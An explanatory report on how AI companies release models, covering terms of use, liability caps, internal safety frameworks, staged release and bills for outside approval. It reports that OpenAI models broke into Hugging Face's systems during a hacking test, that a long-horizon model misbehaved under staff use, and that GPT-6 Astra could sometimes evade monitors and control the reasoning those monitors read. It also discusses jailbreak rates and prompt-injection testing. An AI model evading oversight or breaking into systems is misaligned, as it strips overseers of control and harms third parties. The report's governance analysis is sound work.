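# Terms of use and release practices as safeguards before AI systems reach the public

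## How AI models reach the public and what users agree to

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software. The company that develops the model decides when the public may use it and writes the terms of use, a contract every user has to accept. The terms list forbidden uses and limit what the company owes if something goes wrong. Governments have mostly left both the timing of release and the terms to the companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most efforts to manage the risks of these models are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, published a framework relating its practices to California's transparency law for advanced AI and to the European Union's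 code of practice.

People disagree about whether terms of use and release practices protect anyone before a model is in wide use. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens between the end of training and public release.

### Models, products and weights

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, and this file is the model. A product is the model plus the software around it, such as the chat window, the filters that block some requests, the monitoring, and the tools that let the model browse the web or run code.

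One model can sit inside products that carry quite different risks. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a base model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 comes with conservative safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 drops the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and goes only to a small group of partners. Products can also arrive after the model. OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. (A system card is the developer's report on a model's abilities, test results and safeguards.)

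A test result for a model is only partial evidence about a product that uses it. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, without the extra filters that ordinary users encounter. The finished product is therefore probably harder to misuse than the scores suggest. The scores also provide little evidence about what a new product with new tools might do.

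The other distinction is where the weights are kept. Under hosted access, the developer keeps them on servers it controls, and users send requests and get answers. The developer can watch for abuse, close an account, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and run it on their own machines. The developer then cannot see what people do with it, recall the copies or stop a skilled user from training the refusals away. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot enforce it by closing accounts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published rules on dangerous abilities, accordingly lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a fresh assessment, even of a model already on the market.

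### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a useful case because OpenAI published more than usual about it as the work went on. The company ran the whole process under its Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The developer's own staff are the first people to use a new model, and this stage can also be risky. While Astra was in development, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then encrypted Astra's files, monitored everything the model did with tools, and required it to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it, at first with restrictions. OpenAI alone made these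 decisions. It disclosed some of them in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and similar notices, and others only in the system card.

Staff next test the model's abilities with automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, which may involve outside experts. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level on 1 September and described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have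 been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single web page.

A model at this level needs safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient. Staff describe them in a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could occur, the protection against it, evidence that the protection works, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Astra's protections included refusal training, filters, and a monitor that halts unauthorised actions. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on its other protections for the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

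OpenAI makes release decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders can supply evidence, as the security firm Gray Swan did when it worked with OpenAI to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and documents could hijack Astra. But the framework provides for outside testing only where OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible, and release does not depend on a tester's agreement. OpenAI can also change the framework. On 18 August, sixteen days before the release, the company disclosed that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, which OpenAI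 denies.

Many developers release a model to a limited group they choose before releasing it generally. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic first judged that no existing safeguards were good enough and let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos-class model, then released a public version less than three months later. OpenAI took a narrower approach with Astra. It planned to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later, through a programme named Daybreak Blue, while everyone else got Astra with tighter restrictions.

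General release followed on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first public warning and two days after OpenAI announced that its safeguards sufficed. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for releasing a major model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It published the system card on the day of release, so outsiders could read the full case for releasing Astra only once the model was out. OpenAI amended the card on 9 September to expand on the limits of its behaviour tests, and again on 22 September to correct some health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted. Neither change looks dramatic, but both show that OpenAI was still revising the published evidence after the decision it supported.

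Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. OpenAI runs automated checks on all of Astra's tool use, and when a check is triggered in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning those monitors check. OpenAI decides how to respond to such findings and how much to disclose after an incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats these decisions as a separate part of the process.

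### The parts of the contract

People in the United States accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using ChatGPT. The terms took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents, found the same text in force in October. Businesses have a separate agreement, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom come under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. US users also accept OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular features and prevail over the *Terms of Use* where the two conflict.

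The usage policy is the part of the terms that most resembles a safeguard. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, the sexual exploitation of children, election interference and academic dishonesty, among other things. They also forbid bypassing OpenAI's safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who tests the product uninvited breaks the rules. OpenAI can make exceptions for approved partners. It enforces the policy by monitoring use and closing accounts, and users who think it has made a mistake can appeal to the company.

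Until October 2022, outside developers who built an application on OpenAI's models had to submit it and wait for approval. OpenAI ended the wait that month. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it also stopped requiring developers to register their applications and switched to monitoring for violations. Its current policy still requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement customers and for businesses that resell direct access to its models.

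OpenAI's terms also disclaim any warranty, which is a promise about quality. OpenAI provides the service "as is", does not promise accurate answers, and has users agree to rely on them at their "sole risk". Users are responsible for checking the output. Such disclaimers are common in the industry. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found them in all six consumer services they compared in *Terms of (Ab)Use*.

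The liability cap limits what a user can recover. OpenAI excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits or lost data. For other losses, it will pay no more than the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, or $100 if that is more. Someone paying $20 a month could thus recover at most $240, and someone on the free version $100. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) count only six months of fees, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. Both companies apply these limits only as far as the law allows, and some states and countries do not allow all of them.

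An indemnity in the terms of use requires the user to cover the company's losses from other people's claims. Suppose a customer uses an AI agent to tidy up a database and the agent damages a supplier's records. If the supplier sues the AI company, the company can make the customer cover the costs. OpenAI requires this indemnity only from businesses and organisations. Anthropic also requires it from individuals, and makes them responsible for all "Actions", its word for what the system does on a user's behalf. The arrangement made more sense when a person read each answer before acting on it than it does when software carries out a long series of steps unattended. Treude (2026) raises this problem about the terms of nine coding tools in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*. OpenAI offers one indemnity of its own, which protects businesses that build on its models against claims that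 the output infringes copyright or other intellectual property.

OpenAI's users agree to try to resolve a dispute informally for 60 days and then take it to arbitration, a private hearing before a retired judge or a lawyer whose decision is final. They give up the right to a jury trial and to join a class action, in which many people with small losses sue together. Users can still go to small claims court, and they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. Anthropic's consumer terms don't require arbitration and send disputes to the courts of San Francisco.

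Finally, OpenAI may change the terms. It gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, and other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Users who object can stop using the service, but they have no way to propose a change or hold OpenAI to the old version. The one exception is that users who opt out of new arbitration terms keep the last arbitration terms they accepted.

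### Staged due process and two tests

In law, due process means that an authority must follow a fair procedure before it takes something away from someone. Staged due process applies this idea to AI releases through a fixed series of checks before each expansion of access, with set criteria, an independent decision, recorded reasons and a way to challenge the decision.

OpenAI wrote down its thresholds more than a year before it released Astra, ran its checks in a known order, and published its reasons. But the decision was not independent, because the people who approved the release lead the company that sells the model. There were also few ways to challenge the outcome. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, but a hospital that fears an attack by someone using Astra has nowhere to object before release. By contrast, a user whose account OpenAI has closed can at least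 appeal.

One useful test of any of these practices is whether it changes what the developer or the user does before harm occurs. OpenAI's delay of Astra while it strengthened the safeguards meets this test. A liability cap mainly settles who pays afterwards, and would meet the test only if it also affected how careful people were beforehand.

The other test is whether anyone other than the seller can say no. The company's board and staff count as part of the seller, however conscientious they are. A regulator whose consent the law requires meets this test. An outside laboratory that reports its findings to the developer does not, because the developer is free to go ahead anyway. OpenAI's delay meets the first test but fails the second, because OpenAI imposed the delay and could also end it. A court that awards damages can overrule the seller, but the ruling comes too late for the person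 already injured, so a lawsuit meets the first test only to the extent that the prospect of one makes developers more careful in advance.

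## The developers' case for staged release under their own rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release models under rules they wrote themselves, and each company makes the final decision itself. They argue that a developer learns how to make a model safe largely by letting people use it, first a few and then more. The companies are supposed to use their written rules to identify when an ability has become too dangerous for that approach and needs stronger protection before people use it.

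### Learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, gives the fullest statement of the argument. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can, to arrive in one jump. If so, every earlier model is practice for that jump and should be treated with more caution than its abilities seem to require. This is why OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. Experience with the current model is therefore the best available guide to the next one, and so, in OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company calls this practice iterative deployment.

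Developers argue for staged release partly because no team will think to test everything that millions of people will try. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company learned this from a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access, and the model misbehaved in ways that none of the existing tests had covered. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access for staff.

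This is a convincing example of learning from use, but the users were OpenAI's own employees, whom the company could watch closely and stop at any time. The episode is good evidence for small, monitored steps but much weaker evidence for general release, where some users intend harm and mistakes may hurt people who have never heard of the product.

OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. A bank that has dealt with clumsy AI-written scams, for instance, is better prepared for convincing ones. That seems right, but adaptation needs both small steps and time between them, and OpenAI sets no minimum interval. The public had less than four weeks' warning of GPT-6 Astra.

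A developer can also correct mistakes for as long as it alone hosts the model, though corrections limit only future harm. OpenAI accepts that anyone planning to share a model's weights should first consider how a malicious person could modify it.

Finally, developers combine several safeguards. OpenAI borrows the idea of layered defence from aviation and nuclear power, where an accident happens only if every layer fails. Its November 2026 outline includes sealed test environments during research, behaviour tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse once the public has it.

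Layering safeguards reduces the risk of misuse but does not eliminate it. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse about 8.5% of requests. If a monitor missed one in ten of those, a figure chosen only for illustration, 0.85% of requests would get past both safeguards. An attacker who made 100 attempts would still have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, which is why developers also try to detect attackers and close their accounts. These calculations assume that each failure is independent of the others, which is optimistic because a prompt disguised as routine software maintenance might fool the model and the monitor for the same reason.

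Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected to the company's account of its own history. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the March 2025 post subtly favours releasing a model unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If developers learn about dangers mainly by releasing models, they will rarely have such evidence beforehand, so a company that requires it before holding a model back will nearly always go ahead with the release.

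OpenAI allows for exceptions. It expects that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, and it might then restrict them to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the tools and discoveries the AI has produced. A more basic reason for exceptions is that learning from mistakes works only when the mistakes are survivable. Nobody wants to discover by experience that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Safety frameworks are meant for these cases, and OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that new kinds of risk may require strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

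### How a test result becomes a decision

OpenAI puts an ability on its main watch list only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or to cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021. And it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

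This bar is so high that a wave of fraud that ruined several hundred families would fall well below it. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, but a model can pass every check in the framework and still do a lot of damage. In the April 2025 version, the company removed political persuasion from the list because it did not fit the definition, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

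OpenAI sets thresholds for each ability on the list. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a danger without precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic technical training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process by itself when connected to the right equipment.

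Staff then measure how close the model comes. They start with automated tests, having decided beforehand what score counts as a warning. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Testers use the best tools they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

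OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the score alongside everything else staff know about the model. Before making a judgement, the group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory.

Before release, a model that reaches High in biology needs security strong enough to protect it from theft and safeguards against misuse. For each way the harm could occur, staff have to support at least one of three claims: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitors will stop them before the damage reaches an unacceptable scale, or only trustworthy people have access. For each safeguard, staff choose a measure and a pass mark. They might measure how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices.

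The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release or ask for more evidence. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it proposes better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The weak point is the standard the safeguards have to meet. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no number to the phrase, and the examples of safeguards and pass marks in its appendix are illustrative, not binding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credited the 2025 version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that OpenAI gave no level of assurance and so had not committed itself to much. The objection is fair, because OpenAI has committed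 itself to asking certain questions before a release but much less to any particular answer.

OpenAI's rules were least settled for the hardest case, models at the Critical level. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached it before the update. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on the model in August 2026. OpenAI worked out the necessary protections while Astra was in development. These included stricter isolation from the internet and a rule that staff who get a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI announced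 the rewrite of its framework on 18 August. More than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

OpenAI would say this is how the system should work. It revises the framework on purpose, so that it isn't bound by methods that are no longer useful. But the company was defining the standard and judging Astra against it during the same few weeks, while a commercial release depended on the result. Even a conscientious team would find it hard to keep those two jobs separate.

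### Who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve for one year unless the leadership reappoints them. The leadership may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board, which sits above the chief executive, can demand information, reverse a decision or order a different course.

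Google DeepMind's arrangement is different, although its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) starts in much the same way, by identifying the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company checks for these levels throughout a model's life and plans how to deal with them. According to ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before a model's broad release.

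On paper, this is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because the body approves instead of advising. How much stronger depends on who sits on the body and who can remove them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new text, praised the company for requiring better security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it found the new governance section thin and concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

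Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees it. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, this officer and the chief executive made the final decisions together. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, sets rules for outside review of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, including how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

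At each company, the people who can overrule a release decision work for the company or sit on its board. These frameworks can delay a model, as Astra's case shows, but none of them gives anyone outside the company the power to do so.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before either of its two rivals had a comparable framework. The policy defined increasing levels of ability and matched each with a set of protections, which it called AI Safety Levels. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company also committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Other developers followed with similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development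 among the usual parts of such policies.

Version 3 replaced this structure on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now separates the steps it will take on its own from those it recommends to the industry. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, one of the recommendations concerns a demanding security level on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic also dropped its 2023 pause commitment, according to the same page.

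Anthropic added two kinds of standing document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports set out the company's argument that its models are acceptably safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and has a section on how the argument could be wrong. This is better than only announcing that a model has passed, because a reader who disagrees can at least find the step they dispute.

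MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarises the company's three reasons for the change: the thresholds turned out to be blurred, regulation moved slowly, and a company could hardly meet the requirements at the highest levels on its own.

The blurring is a serious problem for any framework of this kind, because a promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell where the threshold is. The original design relied on tests to show whether a model was above or below each threshold. In practice, Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, a phrase quoted in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was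 becoming difficult.

Still, this does not obviously justify dropping the promise. A company that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold could decide to stop earlier, and uncertainty about the thresholds would be an argument for more caution if not for the problem of acting alone. Security good enough to keep out a hostile government, for example, may take so much time and money that the company falls behind, and the public gains little if thieves can take a similar model from a competitor.

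Anthropic (2026) describes good risk governance as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with version 3.4, which was still current in early December. The August Risk Report lists changes including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may well have improved the policy, but a hospital or government that wants to rely on it has to check which version is in force and has no say in the next one.

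The Roadmap raises a related difficulty. One of its goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that would match or beat all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. The bounty pays people who find ways around the company's safeguards. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic announced that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with the bounties it had run since April. Unlike most corporate targets, the goal was specific and possible to fail, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

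### Rivals and the cost of restraint

Developers that write their own rules, can change them at any time and evaluate their own work look like poor guardians of the public. They have begun to address the concern about self-evaluation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company. The groups work under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but OpenAI's leadership still decides what to release.

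Developers defend how they write and revise their rules mainly by pointing to competition. If the most careful company promises to stop at a certain point and does so, they argue, its rivals will reach the same ability a few months later and release it with weaker protection. The public will face the danger anyway, and the careful company will have lost revenue, researchers and influence over how others behave. In their view, a careful developer therefore does more good by staying at the front of the field.

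The developers' case has some merit. OpenAI argued in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced abilities "tend to diffuse quickly" and would probably not stay with a few American laboratories for long. It also estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A competitor that skips the monitoring can spend that money on a better or cheaper product.

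OpenAI wrote this reasoning into its framework, in a section on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more release adds to what is already there. If another developer releases a system with a High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must acknowledge the change publicly. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back this up.

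If anyone can already get detailed help with a certain cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects almost nobody by refusing to give the same help, and it loses customers with legitimate reasons to ask. In that case, lowering the requirement does little damage, and the duty to announce the change is a safeguard because it lets critics dispute the change.

The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable than the rival's or easier to use, because an attacker who failed with the rival's model could then succeed with OpenAI's. It hardly works for accidents. If OpenAI's agent breaks into a hospital's computers because the company relaxed its controls, the hospital is no better off just because another company's agent might have done the same.

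The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weaker than it sounds. If safeguards were graded from 0 to 10 and a competitor released a comparable model at 3, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop from 8 to 4. If a third company then released one at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2 and still be more protective than the worst competitor. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether that condition is met, and each careless release raises the level of risk against which it measures the next change. Even in the ordinary procedure, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses a set of safeguards.

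Anthropic has made a similar connection. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in the July 2026 revision. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

The competition argument is only a partial defence of self-regulation. It gives a company a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to judge its own tests, since an outside examiner could, at least in principle, apply the same standard at the same speed. Taken literally, it would also excuse every developer, because the least careful can claim that others are about to catch up, and the others can point to someone less careful.

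Unilateral restraint is also possible. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its standing promise to pause. It is too early to know what Anthropic will lose by pausing or how long the pause will last, and the company can end it at any time. But the pause is hard to reconcile with the claim that no leading developer can hold back unless the others do.

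Developers concede a weakness in their own rules when they argue from competition. If rivals' behaviour limits how careful a company can be, its published rules are least dependable when the race is closest, which is also when the public most needs them. The companies more or less acknowledge this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading laboratories together with government measures that "shift incentives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He devotes much of the essay to the legislation he would like to see.

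## The case for outside approval or legal liability

Supporters of outside approval want a law that would bar developers from releasing a model until an independent body agreed. Supporters of legal liability would leave the release decision with developers but make them pay for the harm their models cause, even if nobody can show that they were careless.

Supporters of outside approval and supporters of legal liability both think a developer is the wrong judge of its own model, because it earns the revenue from an early release while other people bear much of the risk. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California Senator Adam Schiff (2026) compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving private companies to regulate themselves. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, wants government institutions or "credibly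 neutral third-party experts" to make sure developers properly investigate and reduce the risks.

Outside approval requires a body that understands a model well enough to judge it in advance, while liability requires only that a court can work out afterwards what caused the damage. Because the court acts after the damage is done, liability prevents harm only through the developer's fear of having to pay.

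### The comparison with medicine

The usual model for outside approval is government regulation of new medicines. In the United States, a company must send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop the first human trial. The company then tests the drug on gradually larger groups of people, and it cannot sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the results and approved it.

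Existing proposals cover most of the steps in a similar process for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that oversight begin before the model exists. A developer might have to submit a safety case before a very large training run, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run itself, as they do with rocket launches. The last step is a "release gate", where regulators use independent tests to decide whether to allow release. If the results are not good enough, they could demand more tests, further training or stronger safeguards.

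In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose assigning access to AI systems by tier. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses that need more would have to register, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, with full records of their use. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent evaluation body certify these assignments. As an illustration, the table applies their conditions to successive stages of a single model's release, though this is not part of their own scheme.

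| Stage | New medicine | Possible sequence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before human use | Laboratory and animal tests | Safety case before the training run |
| Phase 1 | Roughly 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose | Staff use the model in a sealed environment while outsiders test for dangerous abilities |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients, to see whether the drug works | A small number of vetted organisations, with full logging |
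| Phase 3 | Up to about 3,000 patients, to confirm the benefit and find less common side effects | Several thousand registered users, with pass marks fixed in advance |
| Decision | FDA review, usually about ten months | Release gate |
| Afterwards | Reports of side effects | Incident reports and fresh checks after major changes |

A trial of 3,000 people finds common problems but can miss rare ones. If none of them has a serious incident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, which would still allow up to a thousand incidents among a million users. Medicine can accept this limit because a side effect normally harms one patient at a time, whereas a single misuse of a capable model might harm thousands. The vetted users in an AI trial are also the people least likely to build a weapon with the model, so testers have to act as attackers.

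The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, which lets it weigh benefits against harms. It can accept side effects in a cancer treatment that it would reject in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no such condition. Toh and Jain get around this by grading a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record, then applying the strictest tier that any of these indicates. A developer could not get a dangerous model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. This seems workable, but it leaves out the benefits almost entirely, so it resembles explosives licensing more than drug approval.

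Models also change after release. A drug stays the same after the FDA approves it, but OpenAI added always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra 26 days after releasing it. A regulator would need a rule about which changes require a new decision, and under a lax rule a developer could win approval for a modest model and add the risky parts later. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate because other people can change them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200 of computing. Approving the original model therefore means little unless the regulator has also tested what the model can do without its safeguards.

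Delay can also do harm. If OpenAI had submitted Astra for review on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a ten-month review would have ended in June 2027. Software companies that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own products would also have had to wait. The public blames drug regulators for approving a harmful drug but seldom for patients who died waiting for a good one, which gives regulators a reason to be slow. Officials in charge of AI would have the same reason.

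Regulators might not know enough to judge a model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, warned that a pre-release gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. A draft bill from June 2026, summarised by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would have authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Belfield estimated in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two of the largest training runs a year. That is at most 20 models a year, or $5 million for each if CAISI spent all the money on them. This does not look hopeless, although CAISI would have to compete with the developers for staff.

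The small number of companies makes regulatory capture more likely, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FDA already gets much of its drug-review budget from fees that drug companies pay. AI developers are helping to write the rules they would live under. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic's proposal would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model. Anthropic may well understand the risks better than most legislators, but a company has an interest in a high threshold and in having only one agency to persuade.

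### Three bills in Congress

A bill before Congress in 2025 would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a programme run from the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). At the start of December 2026, Congress had three more developed proposals before it, none of which had become law.

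Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found a similar structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. States could keep stronger laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and what happens when the regulator does nothing.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator does not act, the model cannot be released. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check developers' work, would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress draws a similar conclusion from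 OpenAI's wait for the government's go-ahead before widely releasing GPT-5.6. Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval and most clearly gives someone other than the seller the power to block a release.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the companies' own staff used them. Testing required only before public release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models responsible were still in testing. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep humans in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues believe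 this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

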